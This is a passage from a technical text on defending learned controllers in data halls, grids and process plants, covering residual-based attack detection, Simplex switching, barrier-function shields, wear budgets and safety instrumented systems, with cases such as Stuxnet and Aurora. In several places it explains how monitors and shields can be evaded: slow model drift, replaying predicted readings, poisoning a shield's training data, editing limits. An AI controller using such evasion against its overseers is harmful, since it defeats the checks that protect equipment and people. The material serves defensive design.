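Once the controller is running, each new reading tests its model. Chamanbaz, Dabbene and Bouffanais (2019), in *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems*, built such a test into MPC. It compares each reading with an earlier prediction and updates a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + error − allowance).

The allowance covers ordinary model errors and noise. If the total exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

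Suppose the allowance for the invented hall is 0.5 °C and the threshold is 3 °C. With the doubled cooling effect and no correction, the first two errors are 2.5 and 3.75 °C. The total rises to 2 °C and then to 5.25 °C, so the alarm goes off after ten minutes, when the hall is at 29.75 °C. If someone overstates the cooling effect by only 10 percent, the error never exceeds 0.5 °C and no alarm goes off, but the hall gets no warmer than 26.5 °C.

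A controller that corrects its predictions needs a second alarm on the size of the correction. Otherwise, an attacker could change the model slowly enough for the correction to keep each new error small.

Chamanbaz and colleagues also require each new plan to stay close to earlier predictions. If the permitted distance is too small, the controller performs worse, but if it is too large, attacks are easier to hide. Setting the alarm threshold similarly means balancing false alarms against missed attacks, which engineers usually do by running many simulations.

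The method assumes that the attacker cannot alter commands and readings at the same time. An attacker who controls both and knows the plant could send harmful commands to the equipment and return the readings the controller predicted. This kind of monitoring also cannot detect false costs or limits, because the plant then behaves as predicted.

### Protecting the configuration

Costs and limits need protection before the controller loads them. An owner can keep them in a version-control system, which records who changed what and when and lets engineers quickly restore an old file. The owner can also set the controller to accept only files with a valid digital signature, so that an intruder without the signing key can't substitute another file. But a signature does not catch an honest mistake or a change made in the running program's memory.

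Engineers can look for mistakes by running the old and new configurations on the same test cases and comparing their commands. At 26 °C with a load of 10 units, the correct configuration of the invented hall commands 10 units of cooling. The configuration with the doubled cooling effect commands 5, a difference a reviewer would easily notice.

A second copy of the limits, kept outside the optimiser, guards against someone relaxing the first. Google's 2018 cooling system had this protection in its local control system. The second copy is less useful if an attacker tightens a limit. If an attacker lowered the controller's maximum cooling from 14 units to 9, the second copy would still allow up to 14 and would accept every command until a separate temperature limit intervened.

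Controllers that refit their models during operation also need limits on how far new data can change those models. Suppose engineers calculate the hall's cooling effect from the equipment's specifications, and the software rejects any fitted value that differs from theirs by more than 20 percent. This rules out the doubled value, and the largest permitted error would leave the hall at 27 °C even without a correction. The software must compare each new fit with the engineers' fixed value rather than the previous day's fit. Otherwise, an attacker could raise the value by 20 percent a day and double it in four days.

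The two-model design by Aswani and colleagues offers more freedom because only the learned model changes. Poisoned data could still waste energy, but it could not make an unsafe command pass the second model's safety check if the error bounds are correct and the fitting program cannot alter the second model.

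## Damage done by permitted commands

Even limits enforced outside the controller cannot prevent damage that builds up while every command and temperature stays in range. In a within-envelope attack, an attacker could cause such damage through false readings, a backdoor or an altered cost function. The same damage can occur without an attacker if the controller's reward leaves out wear.

### Damage that depends on history

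A typical limit compares one value with a threshold at one moment, but much equipment damage depends on how often something has happened or how long it has lasted.

| Damage | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Start-stop wear in motors and compressors | Number of starts and the time between them |
| Thermal fatigue, or cracking as parts expand and contract | Number and size of temperature swings |
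| Wear in valves and tap changers (switches that adjust a transformer's voltage) | Number of movements |
| Battery ageing | Number and depth of charging cycles, time spent hot or nearly full |
| Resonance | Time spent at speeds where a machine vibrates strongly |
| Insulation ageing | Temperature and time, including long periods just below a limit |

The staged policy in the invented data hall provides 9 units of cooling below 26 °C and 14 units otherwise. With a constant heat load of 10 units, it runs its second stage for one minute, which cools the hall to 25.6 °C, then turns that stage off for four minutes while the hall warms back to 26 °C. Every command and temperature is within limits, but the second stage starts 288 times a day. At that rate, a compressor that can survive 100,000 starts would wear out in less than a year.

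*Rocking the pocket book* (Krotofil, Isakov and colleagues, 2015) sorts the effects of attacks on industrial processes into three overlapping classes. Equipment damage comes from overstress, which speeds up ordinary wear, or from breaking a safety limit. Production damage means lower quality or quantity of output, higher operating costs or more maintenance. Compliance violations include accidents, illegal pollution and failures to meet contracts.

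Overstress and production damage can both occur inside a safety envelope. For example, moving a flow valve rapidly can form vapour bubbles that eventually wear it out and make it leak. Loss of product quality can matter even more than damage to equipment. Krotofil and colleagues quote paracetamol prices of €1 a kilogram at 98 percent purity and €5 at 99 percent, so a small loss of purity can cost a plant most of its product's value. *Baiting AI* (Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues, 2026), a study of threats to water treatment, showed on an industrial test bed that an attack can shorten the life of actuators and lower product quality.

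### How a transformer ages

For some kinds of damage, engineers have a formula that converts a history of operation into a single number. *A Thermal-Electrical Co-Optimization Framework for Active Distribution Grids* (2026) gives one for transformer insulation, from a guide by the engineering association IEEE:

ageing rate = exp(15000/383 − 15000/(θ + 273)),

where θ is the temperature in °C of the hottest spot in the windings. At 110 °C the two terms are equal and the rate is 1, which counts as normal. At 120 °C the difference is 39.165 − 38.168 = 0.997, and the rate is exp(0.997) = 2.7. At 130 °C the rate is 7.0.

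Total ageing is the ageing rate multiplied by the time spent at that rate. According to Weschler, an instrument supplier, the IEEE guide sets the normal life of insulation at 180,000 hours, or about 20.5 years, at 110 °C.

Suppose the invented hall's transformer normally runs at a hot-spot temperature of 110 °C and has a limit of 130 °C. A controller cannot set this temperature directly, but it can raise it by running large motors while charging batteries. If it raises the temperature to 130 °C for half an hour four times a day, and warming and cooling take no time, the insulation ages by 22 × 1 + 2 × 7.0 = 36 hours in every 24.

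The table compares this pattern with others that respect the limit. Its last column uses a failure curve from *Stochastic framework for scheduling preemptive upgrades of distribution transformers* (2025), in which the chance of failure by an effective age of A years is 1 − exp(−(A/112)^3.5).

| Hot-spot temperature | Hours of ageing per day | Insulation life (years) | Chance of failure within 20.5 years |
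|---|---|---|---|
| 110 °C all day | 24 | 20.5 | 0.3% |
| 110 °C with four half-hours at 130 °C | 36 | 13.7 | 1.1% |
| 120 °C all day | 65 | 7.6 | 8% |
| 130 °C all day | 168 | 2.9 | 91% |

The same limit therefore allows insulation life to range from less than three years to 20.5 years. Constant operation near the limit is far more dangerous than brief excursions, which shorten insulation life by a third but are unlikely to cause an early failure, because a transformer can keep working long after its insulation has passed its nominal life.

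Monitoring only the average temperature would understate the damage. With the four excursions, the daily average is 111.7 °C. The formula gives 28 hours of ageing for a day at that constant temperature, compared with 36 hours when the excursions are counted separately.

Other insulation ages differently. *Impact of Reactive Power Assumptions on Physics-Informed Assessment of Transformer Ageing*, by Lu, Brown and colleagues, uses a rule for ordinary paper insulation in which the ageing rate doubles with every 6 °C rise. Under that rule, the insulation ages ten times as fast at 130 °C as at 110 °C, rather than seven times.

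### Which Stuxnet commands were permitted

Stuxnet was malware that attacked PLCs, not learned controllers, at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. The plant enriched uranium gas in centrifuges arranged in groups of 164. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) reconstructed two different attacks from the malware's code.

The earlier attack raised the gas pressure by closing valves. This was a routine command, which the plant used to isolate faulty centrifuges while the others kept running. According to *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1*, by the US research institute ISIS, the malware closed the valves of 110 of the 164 centrifuges in a group and left the rest open. One of its conditions for stopping was that the pressure near the gas inlet reached five times the normal value.

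Each valve command was therefore permitted, even though the commands produced a pressure outside the permitted range. The plant had separate controllers that opened exhaust valves when the pressure exceeded a setpoint. Langner concluded, with some uncertainty, that the malware kept these valves from opening by falsifying the calibration of the pressure sensors. It also replayed 21 seconds of normal readings to the control room.

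The later attack, from 2009, changed the rotors' speed. For 15 minutes the malware commanded 84,600 revolutions per minute (rpm) instead of the normal 63,000. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) put the highest speed the rotor could withstand at about 84,000 to 86,000 rpm. A limit set any reasonable margin below that speed would have blocked the command. But the motors could run at up to 100,000 rpm, so a limit based on the motor's rating would have allowed it.

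About a month later, the malware commanded the centrifuges to slow to 120 rpm and then return to normal speed, which took 50 minutes in all. No speed in this sequence was above normal, and a centrifuge passes through the same speeds whenever it starts or stops. But at certain critical speeds in that range, the rotor vibrates and can break. These commands are the closest Stuxnet came to a within-envelope attack, although it also switched off the motor drives' warnings and safety controls, which no sensible envelope would permit.

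How much damage Stuxnet did is uncertain. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, and Albright and colleagues considered the malware a reasonable but unproven explanation. The rotors may have slowed so gradually that they lost less than a fifth of their speed before the slowdown ended. Up to a tenth of these centrifuges failed each year anyway, so sabotage would have been hard to distinguish from ordinary breakage.

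Krotofil and colleagues classify the earlier attack as a violation of safety limits and the later one as overstress. Langner's analysis suggests the distinction is less clear. The earlier attack was probably meant to weaken the rotors without destroying them immediately, while the later one commanded a speed close to the maximum they could withstand.

### Which Aurora commands were permitted

In March 2007, the Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a diesel generator by repeatedly opening and closing a circuit breaker. Waltman's *Aurora* gives the generator's weight as 27 tons and the test's length as three minutes. A generator must turn in step with the grid before a breaker connects them. In the test, the generator drifted out of step while the breaker was open, and closing the breaker again twisted the shaft violently.

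Zeller (2011), in *Common Questions and Answers Addressing the Aurora Vulnerability*, reports more than a dozen such jolts, with torque up to five times normal. Control Global's *18 years later* (2025) reports that the test damaged 14 of the engine's 16 cylinders and destroyed the coupling between engine and generator.

Opening the breaker was a permitted command, but closing it is permitted only when the two sides are synchronized. A synchronism check normally enforces this. Accounts differ on whether the check was active. Zeller, who worked for a manufacturer of protective relays, writes that the test team disabled it as part of the simulated attack. *Aurora Vulnerability Mitigation Techniques using UR Technology* (2015), from GE Digital Energy, another manufacturer, also describes a test without the check.

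By contrast, Power Magazine's *What You Need to Know (and Don't) About the AURORA Vulnerability* says the team disabled no such equipment, and according to Control Global, the team used the existing relay settings. Joe Weiss wrote one of these accounts and co-wrote the other, so they are not independent. If Weiss is right, the installed protection permitted the closings, whereas Zeller's account implies that they broke a rule the simulated attacker had first switched off.

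Zeller also explains that a check at the generator's own breaker, even when active, does not help if the attacker uses a breaker elsewhere on the network, because the check finds no difference between the two sides of the generator's breaker.

Breakers can also close out of step by accident. *A tale of two out of phase synchronizing events at BC Hydro* (2022) describes a crew commissioning generators at a Canadian utility in 2021. After one disturbance, they suspected that the breaker's timing had drifted slightly and continued testing, without considering that the breaker might have closed completely out of step. Control Global mentions a US data centre whose chiller motors were damaged when the local utility's equipment reconnected them. There was too little evidence to tell whether the reconnection was deliberate.

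### When the reward leaves out wear

Training doesn't teach a policy to protect equipment unless wear affects its reward. In the invented hall, suppose the penalty each minute is the squared difference between the hall's temperature and 26 °C. Running the second stage for one minute at a time gives an average penalty of 0.06 a minute and 288 starts a day. Running it for two minutes at a time halves the starts but raises the average penalty to 0.22, because the hall cools to 25.2 °C. Training on temperature alone would therefore favor the pattern that wears out the compressor faster.

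Saving energy can have a similar effect. In Lademann and colleagues' simulation, for example, the policy cut operating costs but ran the gas engines for much shorter periods than the hand-written rules did.

The reward has to penalize wear when it happens. A large penalty for eventual breakdown would not solve the problem, because the discount factor shrinks penalties that come later. With γ = 0.99 and a decision every five minutes, a penalty one day ahead counts for about 6 percent of its value, and one a year ahead counts for practically nothing.

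Replacing a $5,000 bearing in a wind farm can cost up to $250,000 because of the interruption to operations, according to an estimate cited in *Robust Condition-Based Operations & Maintenance* (Altinpulluk, Fallahi and colleagues, 2023).

### Limiting wear and what it costs

**Rate limits** restrict how fast a command can change. They reduce sudden stress but slow the response to real events. If cooling in the invented hall can rise by only 1 unit a minute, a jump in the load from 10 to 14 units warms the hall by 0.6 °C before the cooling catches up. A rate limit can also make resonance worse, because the machine spends longer at each critical speed. Engineers can instead forbid steady operation near those speeds and require the machine to pass through them quickly.

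**Minimum run times** reduce the number of starts. If the hall's second stage must run for at least ten minutes, it starts about 29 times a day instead of 288, but the temperature swings between 22 and 26 °C. A minimum off time can be dangerous. Suppose the stage must stay off for 30 minutes, and the load jumps to 14 units just as it stops at 22 °C. The hall warms by 0.5 °C a minute and reaches its 32 °C limit after 20 minutes, 10 minutes before the second stage can restart. The rule therefore needs an exception for high temperatures, which an attacker could exploit by falsifying the temperature reading.

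Zeller recommends a similar delay before a breaker can close, which gives the generator's protection time to act. The delay has to apply to every breaker that could reconnect the generator, and it slows legitimate switching.

**Cycle counters** record starts, valve movements or tap changes and raise an alarm or block further operations after too many. Zeller suggests counting the close commands a breaker receives in a fixed period. MITRE's *Brute Force I/O* (2020), from a public catalogue of attack techniques, describes how repeated changes to one control point can wear out equipment, and recommends looking for commands that arrive much faster than the device's normal cycle. The second stage in the invented hall could start 288 times a day without any commands arriving unusually fast, so the plant would also need a daily count. But a strict daily maximum could leave the stage unavailable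 when the hall needs it.

**Cumulative damage budgets** add up the damage itself, which lets a controller trade short periods of high stress for longer periods of moderate stress. Suppose the hall's transformer may age by 30 hours a day. Normal operation at 110 °C uses 24 of those hours, and the other 6 allow about one hour at 130 °C or three and a half hours at 120 °C. After that, operators must reduce the load or accept faster ageing. An attacker could use up the allowance in the morning and leave none for the evening peak, so operators might reserve part of it for emergencies.

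A budget is unreliable if its estimate of damage is wrong. Lu and colleagues found that a common assumption about the current drawn by homes can make estimates of transformer ageing significantly too high or too low. *A Critical Review of Grid Integration Challenges and Flexibility Opportunities* (2026), which covers large data centres, notes that distorted currents from power electronics cause extra heating in transformers. An estimate based only on power would miss this. Heat is also only one cause of failure. *Assessing Maintenance of Medium Voltage Cable Networks Under Time-Varying Loading* (2026), which applies similar ageing laws to cables, notes that moisture, mechanical stress and installation defects can make those laws less reliable.

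**Wear terms** add a penalty for damage to the reward or cost function. In the invented hall, a penalty of more than 1.6 for each start makes two-minute runs score better than one-minute runs. Temperature control becomes looser, however, and too high a penalty could discourage starts that the hall needs. Altinpulluk and colleagues instead constrain the optimisation by each machine's predicted deterioration, with a margin for uncertainty. This requires a model of how each machine deteriorates under different loads.

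Reducing wear does not always reduce output. *Plant-Wide Hierarchical Electricity-Heat Coordination for Large-Scale Cold-Region ReP2H Plants* (Qiu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) simulates an 80-megawatt hydrogen plant whose equipment suffers thermal stress as it starts and stops with the renewable power supply. In the simulation, the controller kept the equipment warm with recovered heat and an electric boiler. This eliminated cold starts, reduced fatigue damage, raised hydrogen output by 1.5 percent and cut the cost of hydrogen by 3.2 percent. However, the design needed additional heat exchangers and pipework, so new software alone would not have achieved these results.

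An attacker who can edit the cost function can set a wear term to zero. Counters and damage budgets are harder to remove if they run outside the learned controller and keep their own record of what the equipment has done.

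## Safety envelopes that check and override the controller

Counters and damage budgets limit slow wear, but a single bad command can overheat a plant within minutes. To prevent this, designers put a monitor between the learned controller and the equipment. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two main designs: the monitor either switches the plant to a simpler controller or changes the command just enough to keep the plant safe. Engineers then have to verify the monitor and the fallback, but not the learned controller. This helps because methods for verifying new kinds of controllers have historically arrived years or decades after the controllers.

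### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture is the design that hands over control. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out the principle behind it in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008), Sha explains it with two sorting programs. One is slow but proven correct, and the other is fast but too complicated to verify. The computer runs the fast program under a time limit and lets it reorder the items but not change them. It then quickly checks whether the list is in order. If the list is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the items instead.

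A controller's command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether the command is correct. Sha proposes checking the state it would lead to instead. The monitor rejects any command that might make the plant unstable and accepts all others without verifying that they are correct.

In a plant with a learned controller, Simplex adds a fallback controller and a switch between the two. The switch must act while the fallback can still recover the plant. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal flight controller and a simpler secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can stabilise.

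The arrangement works only if faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the switch or the fallback, and if both always run on time. The University of Illinois paper *Attack-Resilient Simplex (ARSimplex) Architecture for Autopilot System* extends the first condition from faults to attacks by running the normal and secure control software in separate environments on one processor.

Aviation has a standard for this kind of design, ASTM F3269. ASTM International first published it in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and widened it in 2021 to all aircraft systems. It describes how a safety monitor and one or more recovery functions can bound the behaviour of a "complex function", such as a neural network, that engineers cannot certify by the usual methods. The monitor, the switch and the recovery functions must meet the assurance level required for the aircraft's risk. F3269 does not cover cooling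 plants or power grids, but its division into trusted and untrusted parts would apply to them too.

### When the data hall must switch

The recoverable set contains every state from which the fallback can keep the plant within its limits from then on. It is smaller than the set of safe states. In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues call finding this set a key step in deciding when to switch.

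Suppose the learned controller in the invented data hall cuts cooling to zero while the heat load is 10 units, so the hall warms by 1 °C a minute. The fallback takes 3 minutes to restore cooling. If it is triggered at 29 °C, the hall reaches its 32 °C limit just as cooling returns, so the recoverable set is every temperature up to 29 °C. At 30 °C the hall is still within its limit, but it will reach 33 °C before the fallback can cool it.

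The monitor must switch a little earlier than 29 °C, because the hall also warms between checks:

switching threshold = 32 − 1 × (start-up time + time between checks) − sensor error,

with times in minutes and temperatures in °C.

| Time between checks | Fallback start-up | Possible sensor error | Switching threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 3 minutes | None | 28.8 °C |
| 10 seconds | 3 minutes | 2 °C | 26.8 °C |
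| 5 minutes | 3 minutes | None | 24 °C |
| 10 seconds | None (already running) | 2 °C | 29.8 °C |

If the monitor checks only every 5 minutes, the threshold for switching to the fallback is below the hall's normal temperature of 26 °C, so the fallback would always be in control. Several deployed cooling controllers run on a five-minute cycle, so a monitor in a hall that warmed this fast would need to run on its own, faster cycle.

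At a load of 13 units, which is normal on a busy day, the hall warms by 1.3 °C a minute without cooling. This lowers the threshold with a 2 °C sensor error from 26.8 to 25.9 °C, again below normal operating temperatures. Keeping the fallback running on standby would help most, because the start-up time accounts for most of the margin.

These thresholds are set for the worst possible command. A monitor that checks each proposed command can wait longer before overriding the controller. If the learned controller commands 8 units, the hall warms by only 0.2 °C a minute, and the monitor can accept the command up to about 31.4 °C. This limit holds if the sensor is accurate and the equipment keeps delivering 8 units while the fallback starts.

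### Barrier functions and a solar inverter

Most plants have too many variables for a single threshold. Designers can instead use a barrier function h, which is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. It must also satisfy

dh/dt + α × h ≥ 0,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes as the plant moves and α is a positive constant. The safety margin h may shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative. If engineers can find a function that satisfies this inequality while the fallback is in control, they have proved that the fallback keeps the plant safe, assuming the plant model is right.

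In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) used such proofs to derive the switching rule automatically. A microgrid is a small local grid that can run connected to the main grid or on its own. Their learned controller was a neural network that regulated the voltage of a solar inverter, and the fallback was a droop controller, a simple proportional rule common in power systems.

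At each step, the program predicts the value of h one step ahead if the inverter carries out the network's command. It subtracts the largest possible prediction error and switches to the fallback if the result is zero or less. It also switches if any variable could leave its operating range before the next check, because the error estimate is valid only within that range. Most of the hard calculation takes place in advance, so each check requires little computation.

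Damare and colleagues derived certificates for microgrids with up to three energy sources and tested the design in a high-fidelity power-system simulator. They report that the design kept the microgrid safe even when they attacked the neural network, and that the switching rule was not overly conservative. The proof covers any command the network issues but not false readings, because both the switch and the fallback use the measured state.

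### Changing the command instead of switching

A filter leaves the learned controller in charge. In the terms of *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021), it takes in a desired command and puts out an actual one, and the two are the same unless safety requires a change. With a barrier function, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step:

minimise (a − a_L)²

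subject to dh/dt + α × h ≥ 0 and a within the equipment's range,

where a_L is the learned controller's command and a is the command that reaches the equipment. The rate dh/dt depends on a, so the first constraint rules out commands that would use up the margin too quickly.

For the invented hall, let h = 32 − T, where T is the temperature, and let α be 0.1 per minute. If the load is 10 units and cooling responds at once, dh/dt = 0.1 × (a − 10), and the constraint becomes

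a ≥ T − 22.

The hall needs at least 4 units of cooling at 26 °C, 9 at 31 °C and 10 at the limit. If the learned controller sets cooling to 6 units at 31 °C, the filter raises it to 9, but it leaves a setting of 12 unchanged.

The main types of envelope differ in what they need to know about the plant.

| Type | What it does | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed clamp | Moves a command outside a set range to the nearest permitted value | The range alone |
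| Simplex | Hands control to the fallback | A correct recoverable set and a working fallback |
| Shield | Blocks or replaces a command whose predicted result breaks a limit | A model of the next step or steps |
| Predictive safety filter | Changes a command unless a safe sequence of commands would still exist after it | A model of the whole sequence and a fast solver |
| Barrier-function filter | Makes the smallest change that satisfies the barrier inequality | A valid barrier function and a model of how fast the plant changes |

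In practice the names overlap, and many shields also look for the smallest correction. A clamp is the hardest to fool because it makes no forecast, but it is also the crudest. A clamp that sets a minimum of 10 units of cooling would keep the hall from overheating at a load of 10, but the minimum would waste energy at lower loads and be too low at 13.

Limits inside the optimiser are not a safety envelope in this sense. *A Safety-Aware Direct Control Optimization Method for Industrial Data Center Cooling Systems* (2026) describes a program that keeps fan, pump and compressor speeds within fixed ranges, limits how fast each speed may change, and limits supply-air temperature. It reports an improvement of up to 11.7 percent in power usage effectiveness, the ratio of a data centre's total power to its computing power. As with BCOOLER, the temperature limit is only as reliable as the fitted model.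 An intruder who took over the program would also control all three limits.

### Shields for data-centre cooling

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Green Data Center Cooling Control via Physics-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built a shield called Safari. They first trained a policy to imitate a conventional controller's logs, which reduced the number of unsafe commands it tried later. The policy then kept learning while it ran a simulated cooling system, and the shield changed each command only as much as needed to keep the predicted temperature within the limit.

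The prediction comes from physics. In the simplified version in Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Toward Physics-Guided Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green Data Center Cooling Control*, the hall's temperature settles at

supply-air temperature + constant × server power ÷ airflow.

Because the form of this equation is fixed, engineers can fit its constant to logs of safe operation and still predict what would happen at unsafe temperatures. A neural network used for the same purpose needed examples of unsafe operation, which a shield is supposed to prevent.

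In simulation, Safari broke the temperature limit 94.5 to 99 percent less often than policies that learned safety from penalties. It also cut the data centre's total power use by 18 to 26.6 percent compared with conventional control. Wang and colleagues put cooling at more than 40 percent of a data centre's electricity, so these savings could amount to about half the cooling energy or more. That looks optimistic, because it is far above what BCOOLER saved on real equipment. A version for halls with uneven temperatures used 14 percent less power than PID control.

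*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, April 2026) describes a newer design that tests commands in a digital twin updated continuously with sensor data. The program keeps a collection of trained policies. Each policy proposes a command, which the program tries in the twin. If the result would be unsafe, the program replaces the command with the nearest safe one. It then picks the best candidate, which a human expert can approve, change or reject before it reaches the plant.

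In the case study, the best policy used 4.09 percent less energy than a rule-based controller and kept temperature and humidity within their limits at all times. These results come from the twin rather than the data centre itself. The twin was also used to train and select the policies, so any error in it could have affected the training, the safety check and the final score. Its average errors were small, between 0.5 and 2.9 percent for the main temperatures and power readings, but the Darmstadt factory's policy showed that small average errors are no guarantee.

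### Safety learned through penalties

The alternative to an envelope is to make safety part of training. The designer gives each step a cost c for breaking a limit and asks for the policy that will

maximise J(π) subject to E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] ≤ ε,

where ε is the permitted total. A common method, Lagrangian relaxation, turns the constraint into a penalty and raises its weight for as long as the policy exceeds the total.

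Su and colleagues class this as a soft constraint, which a policy may still break. They list shields and projection onto a safe set among the methods that can enforce hard limits if the model is accurate. A limit on a total or an average also permits short violations. If the hypothetical hall may exceed 32 °C by an average of 0.01 °C, a policy can spend 14 minutes a day at 33 °C.

A policy that learns from penalties must enter unsafe states before it can learn to avoid them. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, such a policy often exceeded the temperature limit, even when they set the target temperature conservatively low.

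*BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy behind a shield and penalised it whenever the shield rejected a proposal. The shield prevented every violation during training, including during early random exploration. By the end, it was still rejecting about 10 percent of proposals, so the penalty had not made the shield redundant. Some of the rejected proposals might have been harmless, since the shield kept a wide margin.

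### A shield with an outdated model

BALLAST, from October 2026, also tests what happens when a shield's model no longer matches the plant. The policy in this study changes network addresses, rather than setting pumps or valves, to make a water-treatment plant harder for intruders to map. A badly timed change can delay a command to the equipment. Before each change, a neural network predicts the tank levels and acidity over the next ten seconds, and the shield rejects the change if the predicted values come too close to their alarm limits.

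Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues altered the pump and valve behaviour in the shield's model but not in the simulated plant. They ran each case 50 times for half an hour.

| Error in the shield's model | Violations in 50 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Pump efficiency 5% lower | 0 |
| Pump efficiency 10% lower | 1 |
| Valve friction 15% higher | 3 |
| Combined wear | 5 |

The difference between zero and one violation could be chance, because even with no violations in 50 runs, the true rate could be as high as 5.8 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The trend is clearer, since with combined wear the shielded policy had as many violations as a comparable learned policy with no shield. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues conclude that beyond about 15 percent drift the shield both blocks safe changes and approves unsafe ones, and needs retraining. The study ran entirely in emulation, without industrial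 hardware.

An attacker can also corrupt the shield's model. When an attacker could alter up to 10 percent of the records used to retrain the model, the shield approved an unsafe change in 78.5 percent of trials. Adding a second check that doesn't depend on the neural network reduced this to 12.1 percent. The check compares the change in a tank's level with the water flowing in and out, but an attacker who altered the sensor readings and command records to agree with each other could still get past it.

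The fallback in a Simplex design also depends on a model of the plant. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha note in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how the plant behaves, so that the original design no longer works. If a fault in the invented hall reduced the maximum cooling from 14 units to 9, no temperature would be recoverable at a load of 10. The monitor would still switch to the fallback at 28.8 °C, but the hall would overheat anyway.

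### Slow checks, repeated switching and impossible corrections

A filter can approve a command that is safe at first but becomes unsafe while the equipment is still following it. At 26 °C, the barrier-function filter in the invented hall permits as little as 4 units of cooling, at which the hall warms by 0.6 °C a minute. That is safe if the filter runs every minute and raises the minimum as the hall warms. But the conference version of the Safari study gives 15 minutes as a typical interval for data-centre cooling. If the next check is 15 minutes away, the hall passes 32 °C after ten minutes.

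Returning control to the learned controller too soon makes the system switch back and forth repeatedly. Suppose the learned controller keeps commanding zero cooling, and the monitor returns control to it as soon as the hall is below 28.8 °C. The hall then warms to almost 32 °C while the fallback starts, the fallback cools it at full power for about 8 minutes, and the hall starts warming again. The cycle repeats about every 11 minutes, so the fallback starts some 130 times a day. In some plants, rapid switching can cause instability even if each controller would be stable on its own.

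Damare and colleagues return control to the learned controller only if h is large enough to stay positive for a chosen number of steps at its current rate of change. With h = 29 − T and a margin of ten minutes, the hall would have to cool to 25 °C first. That reduces the starts to about 60 a day, but they continue because the learned controller is still faulty. After a serious violation, BCOOLER stayed off until a person switched it back on.

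Sometimes no correction is possible. If the load in the invented hall rises to 16 units, the filter requires at least 15 units of cooling at 31 °C, but the equipment can deliver only 14. The optimisation then has no solution, so the program needs a separate rule, such as applying full cooling and reducing the servers' work. Without one, the filter might send nothing or repeat its last command.

### What caution costs

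Every allowance for sensor error, model error and delay makes an envelope intervene earlier, which can cancel the savings that justified the learned controller. *Model Predictive Control with adaptive resilience for Denial-of-Service Attacks mitigation* (Cestari, Longari and colleagues, 2024) measured this kind of trade-off for the dam that regulates Lake Como in Italy. The simulation used lake data from 2005 and assumed that the inflow was known perfectly. In each attack, an intruder took over the dam's gates for a day and released the amount of water that would do the most harm.

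The scheme has two MPC controllers. The safe one plans as if an attack will begin the next day. The main one minimises the usual costs of floods, low water and unmet demand from farms, plus a penalty for departing from the safe controller's command. The table shows how far each strategy's cost-function value was above the lowest one.

| Attacks | Ordinary MPC | Main controller with a fixed penalty | Safe controller alone |
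|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4,943 | 41,845 |
| One every two weeks | 1,488 | 0 | 9,853 |
| One a week | 14,645 | 12,516 | 0 |

The safe controller performed best under weekly attacks but by far the worst when there were none. Cestari and colleagues therefore adjusted the penalty continuously, using an estimate of when the next attack would come. When attacks came at changing but regular intervals, this approach beat the safe controller by 1,349 and ordinary MPC by 6,720. When attacks were less predictable, it beat the safe controller by only 119.

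The estimate relies on detecting past attacks and on future ones following a similar pattern, so it gives no warning of the first attack. Most plants will never be attacked weekly, so the row without attacks is the most relevant to them. Unlike Simplex, the scheme has no hard switch and only makes the main controller more cautious. During an attack, neither controller can reach the gates.

### Who can change the limits

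An envelope protects against an intruder only if the intruder cannot edit it. If someone raises the limit in the hypothetical hall's monitor from 32 to 40 °C, the switching threshold rises from 28.8 to 36.8 °C, and the monitor reports normal operation while the servers overheat. Lowering the limit to 28 °C would move the threshold to 24.8 °C and keep the fallback running permanently, which is safe but loses the learned controller's savings.

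Even a local check like Google's would not stop an intruder with engineering access to the site. Owners can make remote changes harder by requiring someone on site to turn a key before the monitor accepts new limits.

The monitor's readings need the same protection. The 2 °C allowance in the invented hall covers a drifting sensor, but an attacker who holds the reading at 26 °C can keep the monitor from switching, whatever the threshold. A second temperature sensor, wired only to the monitor, would reveal the false reading. Process plants go further and install a separate safety instrumented system.

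## Independent safety systems underneath

A safety instrumented system (SIS) is meant to protect the process when the learned controller, its envelope and the fallback have all failed. It uses its own sensors, computer (the logic solver) and final elements, such as shutdown valves or breakers, instead of the control system's. Each safety function, such as a high-temperature shutdown, also has a claimed reliability that engineers must justify, which few software envelopes have.

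Suppose the invented data hall has such a system, with a temperature sensor that nothing else uses. At 31 °C it opens a breaker and disconnects the servers, which cuts the heat load to zero within seconds. It can therefore act later than the fallback controller, which had to start by 28.8 °C, but every trip stops the hall's computing until someone resets the system.

### Integrity levels and probability of failure on demand

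The main standard for these systems in the process industries is IEC 61511, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. Compared with the first edition (IEC, 2003), the current one (IEC, 2017) adds requirements for security risk assessment and for managing changes.

A demand is an event that requires the safety system to act. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that the system fails to act when a demand occurs. The standard sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs).

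| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which it reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
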